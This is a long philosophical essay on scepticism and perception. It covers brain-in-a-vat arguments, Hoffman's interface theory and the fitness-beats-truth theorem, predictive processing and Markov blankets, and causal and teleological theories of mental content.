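Indirect realists traditionally reply that an outside world is the best explanation of our experience. Locke pointed out that our perceptions are orderly and that we don't choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perceptual knowledge gives a more specific argument. If you walk from your front door to the station and back, you have a series of views and then have them again in reverse. If you shut your eyes for half the walk, those views are missing, but the later ones still fit where they should.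 This order seems too elaborate to have no explanation, and its gaps suggest that experience alone can't explain it. Lasting objects in space, which you move among and sometimes don't look at, would explain both the order and the gaps.

Something other than the world we seem to perceive could also explain our experiences. Berkeley's God could have a complete conception of a material world and give you the experiences you would have in it. Or your brain could be kept alive in a vat, connected to a computer that gives you the same experiences. You couldn't tell from experience which explanation is right, because they all predict the same experiences.

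The entry tentatively suggests that the ordinary explanation depends on fewer conditions. God or the computer works by imitating a material world, so that explanation requires both that a material world would have produced these experiences and that the imitation succeeds. The ordinary explanation requires only the first. This may be a reason to prefer it, but it's hard to say how much more likely it makes the ordinary explanation, and there might be rival explanations that don't involve imitation.

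A vat and a computer are outside things, so this rival explanation threatens our beliefs about what the outside world is like more than our belief that there is one. Berkeley's view that God causes our experiences is more of a threat to belief in matter. The reply is compatible with indirect realism, since it is a defence of inferring outside things from experiences. It doesn't answer the representational sceptic, because you can't infer that there are stars unless you can already think about stars.

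### Twin Earth

*Content externalism* is the view that what you think about depends partly on your surroundings and history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* introduces it with a 1975 thought experiment by Hilary Putnam.

Oscar lives on Earth and knows no chemistry. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical structure, which Putnam calls XYZ. It looks and tastes like water. Oscar's twin there, Toscar, has the same sensations and internal states as Oscar, if we describe those states without mentioning what they are about. When Oscar points at a glass and says "That is water", he is right only if it contains H₂O, whereas Toscar is right only if his glass contains XYZ.

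Putnam's conclusion was about words, but Tyler Burge and others extended it to thoughts, because we normally use people's words to report what they believe. If they are right, Oscar and Toscar have different beliefs even though nothing inside them differs.

This gives a realist an answer to the bubble puzzle. Karl can think about stars because he has had causal contact with them, or learned the word from people who have. The sceptic looked for the content of Karl's thoughts only in his evidence and choices. An externalist still has to explain which of its many causes a thought is about.

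### Could you think that you are a brain in a vat?

In 1981, Putnam used externalism against a familiar sceptical story. He imagined a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat. Machines stimulate it so that its experiences are just like yours, and the machines came about by chance, so no programmer links its words to our world. Anthony Brueckner's reconstruction of the argument runs roughly as follows:

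1. You can refer to brains and vats only if you have had the right sort of causal contact with them, or with things in terms of which you could describe them.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has had no such contact.
3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its words don't refer to brains and vats. At best, they refer to features of the program that give it experiences as of brains and vats.
4. It isn't one feature of a program inside another, so what it thinks isn't true.
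5. If you are not a brain in a vat, then your thought "I am a brain in a vat" isn't true either.
6. So whichever you are, that thought isn't true when you have it.

Adding "so I am not a brain in a vat" requires a further premise, that your sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true only if you are not a brain in a vat. Brueckner objected that if you don't know whether you are in a vat, you don't know whether your sentence is about vats or about features of a program. Defenders reply that you can use your language without knowing which language it is, and that whatever it is, your word "vat" refers to vats.

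But then, if you suppose that you are in a vat, you seem entitled to say that your word "vat" would refer to vats in that case too, which would contradict step 3. Gary Ebbs concludes that the argument should start from what we already believe about brains, vats and words, rather than set all our beliefs aside, and show that those beliefs give us no reason to take the vat story seriously. This seems the most defensible version, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a proof that doesn't rely on any beliefs about the world.

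**Recent envatment.** If somebody put your brain in a vat last night, your words would keep their meanings, at least for a while, so your thought "I have hands" would be about hands, and false. Putnam's argument doesn't apply here, because you have spent years in contact with hands and vats. Some philosophers answer that present-day medicine can't do this to anyone. But a person whose captors had secretly developed the technology would believe the same. Some philosophers think the recent version is as serious a problem as Putnam's.

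**Knowing which thought you have.** Oscar can't tell from the inside whether he is Oscar or Toscar. If their thoughts differ, he seems unable to know what he is thinking without studying chemistry. Externalists usually answer that whatever makes his thought a thought about water also makes his belief "I am thinking about water" a belief about water, so the two always match. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) defends the causal theory of reference against this objection in general, but argues that Putnam's own way of supporting the theory leaves him vulnerable to it.

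Michael McKinsey raised the opposite problem in 1991. Suppose Oscar does know, just by reflecting, that he is thinking about water. If he also knows by reflection that nobody can think about water unless water exists, he can deduce that water exists without observing anything, which seems far too easy. One answer is that he can't know the second premise by reflection, because chemists might have worked out the idea of H₂O in a world without any.

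Thomas Nagel thinks Putnam's argument would only force the sceptic to reword the doubt. Instead of worrying that you are a brain in a vat, you could worry, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". Ebbs replies that an externalist can't make sense of this worry. Learning a foreign language may give us new concepts, but they concern things in our own space and time, and we have no idea what it would be to have concepts of anything else.

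Hofweber raises a similar worry with a squirrel, which can't grasp that Greece has an economic crisis. Perhaps we are similarly limited, and some other creature can grasp facts that we can't. Hofweber defends a form of idealism on which we can in principle represent every fact. He doesn't say that our minds make things, so his view allows that dinosaurs existed before we did. But the view rests on claims about how human language works, and he admits that most people should regard those claims as an open question.

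Externalism alone does not refute indirect realism. You could be directly aware only of sense data and still have thoughts about water, because water causes some of those sense data. A few philosophers go further and suggest that even the character of experience depends on your surroundings. If so, a brain in a vat might not have the same experiences as you, and the argument from hallucination could no longer rely on the common kind claim. But Pautz's argument about smells counts against their suggestion.

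### Tables made of bits

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers accepts that we might be living in a computer simulation, but argues that most of our ordinary beliefs would still be true if we were.

Suppose that you have always lived in a computer simulation. Chalmers says that there is still a table in front of you, although it is natural to say that you only think there is. In his view, the table is made of bits. When physicists found that tables consist mostly of empty space between tiny particles, people didn't conclude that there were no tables. If we discovered that the particles were patterns in a computer, we would again have learned something surprising about what tables are made of.

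His reason is that being a table or an electron means playing a certain part in a pattern of causes and effects, and in a sufficiently detailed simulation, something in the computer plays that part. If this is right, the rival explanations in terms of God or a computer are also less threatening, since a God who kept track of every particle would supply something to play the part of the table.

The view helps less if the simulation is new or incomplete. If it began last night, your words still refer to the tables you used to know, and your belief that you are sitting at one is false. If it models only the room you are in, you are wrong about the stars. If the other people in it have no minds, you are wrong to believe that they think and feel, and much of what matters to you depends on that belief. The argument also assumes that anything that plays the role of a table is a table. Somebody who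 thinks that a table must fill a region of space in the way it appears to will say that a pattern in a computer isn't a table.

Chalmers's view is about what tables are, so it is compatible with indirect realism. You could be directly aware only of sense data whether the tables that cause them are made of atoms or bits.

### Does direct realism get rid of the problem?

Indirect realists hold that we are directly aware only of our own ideas, which represent a separate world. Idealists agree that we are directly aware only of our ideas, but deny that the separate world exists. Direct realists believe that world exists and that we perceive it directly.

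It isn't clear that disjunctivism helps us know anything. Even if disjunctivists are right about the oak, you still couldn't tell from the inside whether you were seeing it or hallucinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perceptual knowledge concludes that it is hard to see how the real perception could give you any better reason to believe in the oak. McDowell would reject the assumption behind this conclusion. He thinks that when you see the oak, your reason is the fact that it is there. A hallucinator lacks that reason, even if they can't tell. This won't satisfy someone who wants a reason they could recognise in either case.

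Other sceptical arguments have no premise about representations. Descartes's dream argument needs only two premises: if you know that it is sunny, then you know you aren't dreaming that it is sunny, and you don't know that you aren't dreaming. A direct realist has to answer this argument just as an indirect realist does.

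## Does the science of perception support idealism?

Berkeley and Kant argued for idealism without experiments, but some recent theories of perception seem to point in a similar direction. Westerhoff (2023), in *Idealist implications of contemporary science*, describes idealism as a family of views that share three principles:

- *Representation*: we deal with the world only by way of representations, because perception and reasoning work on these and not on the things they represent.
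- *Formation*: the structure of our minds shapes how the world appears to us, as green lenses give everything a green tint.
- *Non-correspondence*: there is no mind-independent world that matches our representations, even in broad outline. Nothing "out there" has the spatial, temporal, causal or mathematical structure that we find in experience and in physics.

Non-correspondence is the principle that separates idealists from realists. Someone could accept the other two principles and still think that physics gets the basic structure of the world right, and would then be a cautious realist. An idealist in Westerhoff's sense also needn't think that everything is mental. Some idealists accept that a world exists behind our representations but hold that we can say nothing else about it, a view Westerhoff calls *noumenalism*. Others, the *limitationists*, hold that even saying it exists is nonsense.

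Westerhoff claims that if you accept certain scientific theories, you should also accept the idealist principles they contain. He doesn't claim that science has proved idealism. One of his three examples is an interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other two are theories of perception.

### Perception as a computer desktop

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in quite different places on the hard drive, and showing you where would only make the computer harder to use. According to Hoffman's *interface theory*, our perception evolved to work the same way. Tables, neurons and even space and time are part of the desktop, and the reality behind it may be nothing like them.

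In a contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman says we should take our perceptions seriously but not literally. We should still avoid cliffs and snakes, because our perceptions evolved to keep us alive.

Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that an animal's *fitness*, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing, depends on its own needs as well as on the state of the world. For example, an animal can die of thirst from too little water or drown in too much. Natural selection responds only to fitness, so they expect it to favour perceptions that track fitness over those that track the truth.

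Hoffman and his collaborators also suggest why we perceive the world in three dimensions. Spreading information about fitness across perceived space allows some of it to be repeated, which makes errors easier to detect and correct. If so, we perceive things as spread out because this format is reliable, and the world itself needn't be spatial.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turn the argument into a theorem about two animals choosing between things such as foods or territories. The animals have the same senses, which put them in one of a limited number of sensory states. They also know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to produce each sensory state, and how much fitness it would give them. They differ only in how they choose:

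- The *Truth* animal works out the most probable cause of each sensory state on offer. It then picks the sensory state whose most probable cause has the highest payoff.
- The *Fitness-only* animal averages over all the possible causes. It picks the sensory state x with the highest expected payoff, F(x) = Σ f(w) · p(w | x), where f(w) is the payoff of a world state w and p(w | x) is its probability given x.

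In the paper's example, three foods have payoffs of 20, 4 and 3. The best food makes up one seventh of the available food, and the other two make up three sevenths each. Suppose the animals can detect only two smells. The food with a payoff of 4 usually has smell A, and the other two usually have smell B.

Smell A most probably comes from the food worth 4, and smell B from the food worth 3, so the Truth animal picks A. But a fifth of the food with smell B is the kind worth 20. The average payoff is 6.6 for B and 5 for A, so the Fitness-only animal picks B and does better.

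According to the theorem, if there are n sensory states, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), across all possible payoffs and all possible frequencies of world states. This bound is 0.8 for 11 sensory states and approaches 1 as n grows. When Fitness-only strictly dominates, the Truth animals in a large population would die out.

The proof gets this figure by treating every pairing of the two animals' first choices as equally likely. That's hard to justify if similar states of the world have similar payoffs. The most probable cause of a sensory state will then often have a payoff close to the average, so the animals will tend to make the same first choice.

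A bigger problem is that the Fitness-only animal does know something about the world, since it needs to know how probable each food is given each smell. The Truth animal loses because it ignores every possibility except the most probable one. So the theorem gives us a reason to act on all our information about the world, but it doesn't show that perception contains no such information. Prakash and colleagues say that they put both animals in this framework to compare them, and that they themselves reject the idea that perception is inference about an objective world. But the theorem doesn't prove that they are right to reject it.

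### Four patches of water

The theorem holds the animals' senses fixed, but Hoffman also thinks that selection shapes the senses. Suppose four equally common kinds of patch hold 10, 40, 60 and 90 units of water, and drinking there gives an animal payoffs of 1, 9, 9 and 1 respectively. The animal has only two labels for telling the patches apart.

One animal labels patches by the amount of water, seeing those with 10 and 40 units as "less" and those with 60 and 90 as "more". Each label covers one good patch and one bad patch, so the animal's average payoff is 5 whichever label it prefers.

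Another animal's labels depend on the payoff, so 40 and 60 look "good" while 10 and 90 look "bad". Suppose it comes across two patches, each equally likely to be any of the four kinds, and picks the better one. Both are bad a quarter of the time, so its average payoff is ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 1 = 7.

The second animal does better although it can't tell a nearly dry patch from a flooded one. Hoffman and his collaborators found the same pattern in computer simulations of evolution, where labels that followed the amounts died out. (The result depends on a payoff that rises and then falls. If more water were always better, "more" would also mean "good", and neither animal would have an advantage.)

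### Animals with more than one goal

Now suppose that the animals also need to bathe, and that the four patches have payoffs of 1, 1, 9 and 9 for bathing. The animal that sees amounts averages 7, because its labels "less" and "more" separate the bad patches from the good ones. The other animal averages only 5, because each of its labels covers one patch that is good for bathing and one that isn't. Over the two tasks, the animals are tied. If they also need somewhere dry to sleep, with payoffs of 9, 9, 1 and 1, the animal that sees amounts leads by 19 to 17 over the three tasks.

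Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues found this effect in simulations like Hoffman's (*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, 2022). Each simulation began with 1,000 artificial animals that saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as one of two colours, assigned at random. Animals that chose well left more offspring, which inherited their colour assignments with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues counted a way of seeing as *veridical*, or accurate, if all the amounts in one colour were smaller than all the amounts in the other.

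After 1,500 generations with a single payoff function, veridical perception had won in only 8% of the simulations. With five payoff functions it won in 12%, and with 2,000 it won in 97%. But the animals didn't need thousands of goals if their goals were different enough. With two payoff functions that barely overlapped, veridical perception won every time.

These results assume that an animal's way of seeing stays the same when its goals change. Otherwise, it could have one set of labels for drinking and another for bathing. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is not so flexible. An apple doesn't look entirely different when you want to throw it at a predator instead of eating it, and knowing about the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't dispel it. They accept that psychologists still dispute how far goals and beliefs can change what we see, so they present their argument as conditional.

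In 2012, before these simulations, Hoffman and Singh wrote that there was "no principled reason why" serving more goals should make perception more accurate, but they left the question open until someone had modelled it. Prakash and colleagues add that their theorem still holds when payoffs change, because both animals face the same payoffs at any given moment. That is true of the theorem, but it doesn't answer Berke and colleagues. The Fitness-only animal can recalculate its averages for each goal, but an animal that sees dry and flooded patches as the same still won't know which to bathe in after doing so.

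Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general result about animals whose perception stays fixed across tasks. The proof measures how much it matters to tell two world states apart by

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))².

If this is zero, the two states have the same payoff in every task that matters, and the animal can give them the same label without predicting payoffs any worse. If it is greater than zero, sharing a label makes the predictions worse. So an animal with enough labels does best when it distinguishes exactly those states whose payoffs differ in at least one of its tasks. For example, a patch with 40 units and one with 60 have the same payoff for drinking but different payoffs for bathing, so an animal that does both does better if it distinguishes them. On this account, Hoffman's result is the special case in which the animal has only one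 task.

Neither result shows that space and time are real. Berke and colleagues' simulations assumed a world in which amounts had a definite order, and tested whether perception would preserve that order. In Dalla Riva's proof, all that matters is which things share a label. You could swap all the labels without making the animal any worse off, so a desktop with enough different icons would serve it just as well. An animal could therefore distinguish everything it needed to even if its perceptions had a structure quite unlike the world's.

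Prakash, Fields and colleagues address structure more directly in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. As Dalla Riva reports, they proved that the payoffs for a single task very rarely preserve mathematical structures such as an ordering, and that the chance that they do approaches zero as the number of world states grows. But this result too applies to only one task at a time.

### An argument from evolution against what evolution needs

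Hoffman's argument begins with animals that compete for food and water. But if he is right, animals, food and water are icons on our desktop, and so are the fossils and experiments that convinced us of evolution. It is then unclear why we should trust what biologists tell us about them. Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking interface theory* that Hoffman's scepticism defeats itself for this kind of reason.

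One reply appeals to *Universal Darwinism*, the idea that natural selection is an abstract process independent of biological details. It happens wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies vary, and some kinds leave more copies than others. Hoffman can then keep the theorem without believing that animals and DNA literally exist.

Bagwell argues that this leads to a fatal dilemma, and there is at least an obvious difficulty. If we know that things behind the desktop vary and copy themselves, and that their success depends on the state of the world, then we know a fair amount about what is behind the desktop. If we don't know this, we have no reason to think the theorem applies to us.

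A more modest defence is that the argument uses its opponents' beliefs as premises without endorsing them. The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* has this form. It assumes that perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then says that an animal that made no attempt at the truth would do better. The argument could then show that people who believe in both evolution and accurate perception have a problem, without itself relying on evolution. But those people could solve the problem by pointing out that animals have many goals. This defence also doesn't support the stronger conclusion in Hoffman's handbook chapter on the interface theory, that space, time and shape are the wrong terms for describing objective reality.

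Psychonomic Society's *Mind that Epistemic Gap! Perceptions Reside Within, not Outside of, Reality* objects that Hoffman and his colleagues define fitness as depending partly on the objective world. Perceptions that track fitness must then correspond to something about that world, even if they also reflect the animal's own needs.

Westerhoff treats the interface theory as noumenalist because it assumes almost nothing about the world behind the interface except that it exists. At most, that world's states need enough structure for us to talk about their probabilities. These assumptions may be enough to state the theory, but the evolutionary argument for it needs others, including that there are payoffs, copying and competition.

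### Prediction error

According to *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses, using a model of what causes them. The difference between the predicted and actual signals is the *prediction error*, and the brain's main task is to keep this error small.

Suppose you see a dark shape at the end of a hallway and take it for a coat on a hook. Your brain predicts that the shape will stay still. If it moves, the prediction is wrong, and your brain can reduce the error by changing its model, so that you now see a person. It can also reduce errors by making you act. On this theory, you raise your arm because your brain predicts the signals that a raised arm would send, and moving the arm makes the prediction come true.

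Any set of signals could have many different causes, so the brain has to start with assumptions about which are likely. Philosophers call the most general of these *hyperpriors*. One proposed example is that only one object can be in a given place. Another is that light comes from above, which is why a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom tends to look like a bump, or like a dent when it is turned upside down. Westerhoff compares hyperpriors with space and time in Kant's theory, because both limit in advance how the world can appear to us.

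The assumption about light is good evidence for formation, but not for non-correspondence. It usually works because light usually does come from above.

### Is the mind shut in behind a Markov blanket?

The case for a more idealist reading of predictive processing relies on a concept from probability theory. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature and writes a note. A doctor who hasn't met the patient reads the note, forms an opinion, and writes a prescription that also depends on the patient's allergies. We can draw this as a network, with an arrow from each variable to each variable it directly affects.

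The *Markov blanket* of a variable consists of its parents (the variables that directly affect it), its children (the variables it directly affects) and its children's other parents. For the doctor's opinion, these are the note, the prescription and the allergies. The allergies belong in the blanket because an unusual prescription might be due to them and not to the doctor's opinion. The blanket *screens off* the opinion from the rest of the network, which means that once you know everything in the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the opinion from any other variable, such as the patient's actual temperature.

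The philosopher Jakob Hohwy applies this to the brain, whose blanket consists of the sensory receptors and of the signals that the brain sends out, mainly by way of the spinal cord. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world outside affects the brain only by way of the blanket.
2. So the brain has to infer what is outside from what happens at the blanket.
3. So the mind is secluded behind the blanket, and deals directly only with its own model of the world.

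Andy Clark, another philosopher who defends predictive processing, answers that perception and action depend on each other. Instead of working out from a distance what the shape in the hallway is, you can walk up and touch it. Your movements change the signals you get, which guide your next movements, and this keeps perception connected to the world.

Clark also denies that the blanket has a fixed place. If someone relies on a notebook to remember things, we might count the notebook as part of their mind, inside the blanket. Hohwy's side replies that the notebook is outside the skull, so the brain still has to infer that it is there. Clark's allies answer that the person has to interact with a real notebook, because writing in the brain's model of one won't help anyone remember things.

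Hohwy can accept that people interact with real notebooks, since he claims they do so through the blanket. So I don't think the appeal to action alone refutes him, but it does give a reason to doubt his step from 2 to 3. If you can use what happens at the blanket to find a thing, touch it and change it, you are in touch with it in at least one ordinary sense.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning with networks of probabilities. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga and colleagues argue that other writers have since mistaken this feature of a model for a real boundary around an organism or its mind.

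In the hospital example, the blanket depends on which variables we include. If we add the light from the note to the doctor's eyes, the light replaces the note in the blanket, although nothing in the hospital has changed. A statistical boundary also needn't limit what anyone can be aware of. If the doctor goes to see the patient, light from the patient's face screens off the doctor's opinion just as the note did. Direct realists know that we see faces by means of light, but they don't conclude that we see only the light. Hohwy's argument therefore has the same gap as the argument from the star that may have burnt out. Both infer what we are aware of from how a thing affects us.

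### A brain inside its own model

Suppose Hohwy is right anyway, and we know outside things only as the hidden causes of our sensory signals. Westerhoff points out that brains, skulls and receptors must then be hidden causes too. It would be odd if our model represented brains as they really are but not notebooks. Hohwy accepts that the brain is itself a hidden cause.

This leads to a problem like Hoffman's. We learned about prediction error by studying brains, but if we know brains only as parts of a model, it is no longer clear what is doing the modelling. *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, an essay published by IAI, describes two responses. We could treat predictive processing as a useful idealisation that isn't literally true of the mind. Or we could give up the realist assumption and accept that we know the brain only as we represent it.

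Westerhoff takes the second way. Scientists who work on predictive processing usually say that hidden causes produce our sensory signals and affect one another, which gives the outside world a good deal of causal structure. Westerhoff thinks we should treat this as a description of things within our model. He also treats the theory's probabilities as degrees of belief, so they needn't belong to the outside world either. On his reading, the theory is closer to limitationism, since we can't meaningfully describe anything outside the model, although it looks noumenalist at first because it assumes hidden causes.

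This reading may be consistent, but it gives up much of what made the theory worth believing. The theory explained our perceptions as the result of signals that a brain receives from things around it. If brains and signals exist only within the model, they can't explain why there is a model.

### Which of the three principles do the theories support?

Both theories support formation. An animal's needs affect which differences it can perceive, and the brain's assumptions affect how it interprets an ambiguous signal. But a realist can accept this, just as they can accept that a mapmaker chooses what to show.

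Representation is harder to assess because Westerhoff's principle combines the claim that the brain contains a model that can be right or wrong about the world with the claim that we are aware only of that model. Predictive processing, as its defenders usually present it, includes the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it. The interface theory assumes that our experiences stand for states of the world, so it can't be independent evidence for either claim.

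Hoffman's theory denies that our perceptions share the world's structure, but the evidence for this comes mainly from animals with one goal. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle might be one, if it really has only one use for its ball of dung. People have far more goals. Predictive processing supports non-correspondence only if we first adopt Westerhoff's reading of it. So you can accept much of both theories without accepting non-correspondence, the principle that would make you an idealist.

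## What makes a state about one thing rather than another?

If the brain contains a model that can be right or wrong about the world, the states in that model must stand for some things and not others. A state that occurs when you see a horse has many causes, including the horse, the light it reflects and the image on your retina. An animal that only looks like a horse can also cause it. Philosophers who want to explain content in physical terms have to say which of these causes the state is about. Unlike a map, the state can't get its content from someone who interprets it.

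### Sixty horses and five cows

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. He held that a signal carries the information that there is a horse only if, given the signal and certain background conditions, the probability that there is a horse is 1.

Suppose you see 60 horses and 40 cows. A state of your brain, H, occurs for all the horses and for the five cows you see at night. We would naturally say that H means "horse" and that you make five mistakes.

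Dretske's condition rules this description out because it requires a probability of 1. H occurs 65 times and a horse is there on 60 of them, so the probability of a horse given H is 60/65, or about 92%. The probability of either a horse or a cow at night, given H, is 1. So H carries the information that there is either a horse or a cow at night, which is true on all 65 occasions.

A less strict theory might say that H means whatever it correlates with best. One measure of this is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another:

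I(H; C) = entropy(H) − entropy(H | C)

Here C is a candidate for the content of H. The entropy of a yes-or-no matter with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), in bits. H occurs for 65 of the 100 animals, so its entropy is 0.934 bits. If you know whether each animal is a horse, you are uncertain about H only for the 40 cows, 5 of which cause it. The remaining entropy is 0.544 bits for each cow, or 0.217 bits averaged over all the animals, so the mutual information between H and "horse" is about 0.72 bits. If you know whether each animal is a horse or a cow at night, you know exactly when H occurs, so the mutual information is the full 0.934 bits. The best-correlated content is therefore again "horse or cow at night", and if that is its content, H is never wrong.

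Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or"). Whenever the wrong thing causes H, a theory of this kind adds that thing to H's content, so the apparent mistake counts as true. The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. If somebody asks you which animal jockeys ride, you think of a horse even though none is in sight. The question caused your thought, but you didn't mistake the question for a horse.

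*Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) explains why adjusting the required level of correlation doesn't help. The situations that correlate most reliably with H include good viewing conditions, such as a horse being close by in daylight, but those conditions aren't part of the thought that there is a horse. If we lower the level to include distant horses, we also include some of the lookalikes. We also can't set a different level for each state without already knowing what the state means.

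Dretske's appeal to background conditions has the same problem. We could require daylight, which would exclude the five cows. But recognising stars requires darkness, so we would have to know that H is about horses before we could choose the right conditions for it.

Dretske also suggested that a state gets its content during a period of learning. A teacher makes sure that only horses cause H, so if something else causes H after the lessons, it can count as a mistake. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. He also argued that a cow wandering past at night during the last lesson would have caused H, so we could equally say that the pupil had learned to detect either horses or cows seen at night. The teacher meant to teach "horse", but a theory that relies on that intention explains the content of one mind by the content of another.

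A separate problem is how far along the causal chain the content lies. A car's fuel gauge responds to the level of petrol in the tank, but also to the current in the wire behind the gauge. Similarly, H correlates with a pattern on the retina at least as closely as with horses. Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call the task of solving both problems at once using only probabilities and causes "the hard problem".

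### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, starts from the idea that mistakes depend on successes. Cows at night cause H only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, cows at night would stop too, but horses would go on causing H even if cows at night didn't. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the theory, which in this case comes to the claim that H means "horse" if:

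1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything else causes H, its doing so depends on horses' causing H, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and isn't just a fact about how H came to have its causes.

Condition 3 excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

The theory gives the right answer about the five cows without mentioning teachers or daylight. It also gives the right answer about the jockey question, since that question would not cause H if horses did not cause it.

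The main objection is that nobody has explained where the dependence comes from. H is a pattern of firing in some nerve cells, and an electrode in the right place could produce it whether or not horses did. It is unclear why a cow's power to produce the same pattern should depend on a horse's. Fodor can't give the obvious explanation, that H means "horse" and you mistake the cow for a horse, because he uses the dependence to explain why H means "horse".

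A physical explanation might instead be that H occurs whenever a certain outline falls on the retina, and that horses and dimly lit cows both produce this outline. If we changed the brain so that it ignored the outline, neither animal would cause H. If we changed only how horses look, cows at night would still cause it. So the cows' power to cause H depends on the outline, not on horses, and Fodor's conditions seem to imply that H means the outline.

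### What a heart is for

A heart makes a thumping noise and pumps blood, but we say only the pumping is its function. On the usual account, this is because of the heart's history. Hearts spread because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, while the thump was a by-product. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it has gone wrong.

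*Teleosemantics* explains what a state is about in terms of function, meaning what a mechanism was selected to do. If selection gave a mechanism in the brain the function of responding to horses, then its response to a cow at night is a malfunction, even if it happens often. Statistics alone couldn't support this claim, since they describe only what the mechanism does.

Dretske adopted a version of the idea in 1986, and found a difficulty with it in some ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside these bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen and away from the oxygen-rich water that would kill them. If you hold a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. Whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation, as it appears to be, depends on what the magnets are for. They misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is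 less oxygen, but they are working perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

### The frog and the pellet

The best-known case of this kind is the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the wild, these are usually insects, but the frog also snaps at a dark pellet tossed past it. Has its visual system made a mistake?

In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, the content of a signal depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. In a frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. To find the signal's content, we look at the past occasions on which that system helped frogs survive and ask what had to be true of the world for the signal to be useful. There had to be food where the frog snapped. So the signal means "there's frog food there", and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet, because pellets never fed frogs.

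A signal can have this kind of content without being reliable. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, the slap could mean danger as long as diving saved beavers often enough when the danger was real. This is an advantage over Dretske's early theory, on which the slap couldn't carry the information that there is danger if there were even one false alarm under the same conditions.

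Karen Neander says that a frog that snaps at a moving pellet has made no mistake about it. In her theory, a signal represents whatever natural selection favoured the mechanism behind it for responding to. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition, because no frog's visual system could detect it. But ancestral frogs did respond to small, dark, moving things, and that response spread because such things were often edible. So the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet.

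Neander's account still allows for error. If the frog's visual system produces the signal in response to something large and looming, the signal is false. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, make this error when they try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. To exclude the pattern on the retina as what the signal is about, Neander adds that the visual system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the reverse.

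### Why the frog dispute has lasted

Fodor argued that evolutionary history can't determine whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small dark moving things. If the two always occurred together where frogs evolved, a mechanism for detecting one would have worked exactly as well as a mechanism for detecting the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, not just on what occurs together. A heart's pumping and thumping also always occurred together, but hearts were selected for pumping because only the pumping helped animals survive.

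That reply doesn't settle the frog's case. Frogs got fed by detecting small dark moving things, so the detecting and the feeding, unlike the thump, both helped the mechanism to spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example, a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where it reaches richer pasture and stays healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and biology doesn't single out one of them as *the* function. Millikan and Neander each pick out a link in such a chain, using a rule about which part of the history matters for content.

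Both rules have problems. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is nearby. So critics say that under Millikan's rule, the frog's signal should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She can exclude from that meaning conditions that never vary, such as gravity, but the presence of a crow does vary.

Paul Pietroski pressed a related objection with imaginary animals called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy the colour, and climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of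 them to get near a red flag. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, "red".

Millikan accepts the consequence. She thinks we have to distinguish what a state represents from the properties that cause it, since otherwise no animal could represent something as food. Nutrition is invisible, so it can't cause a visual state. This is a limitation of Neander's approach, which Neander acknowledged by restricting its scope. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander offers a theory only of low-level, nonconceptual cognition. The theory couldn't cover a thought about tomorrow, because tomorrow can't have caused the thought.

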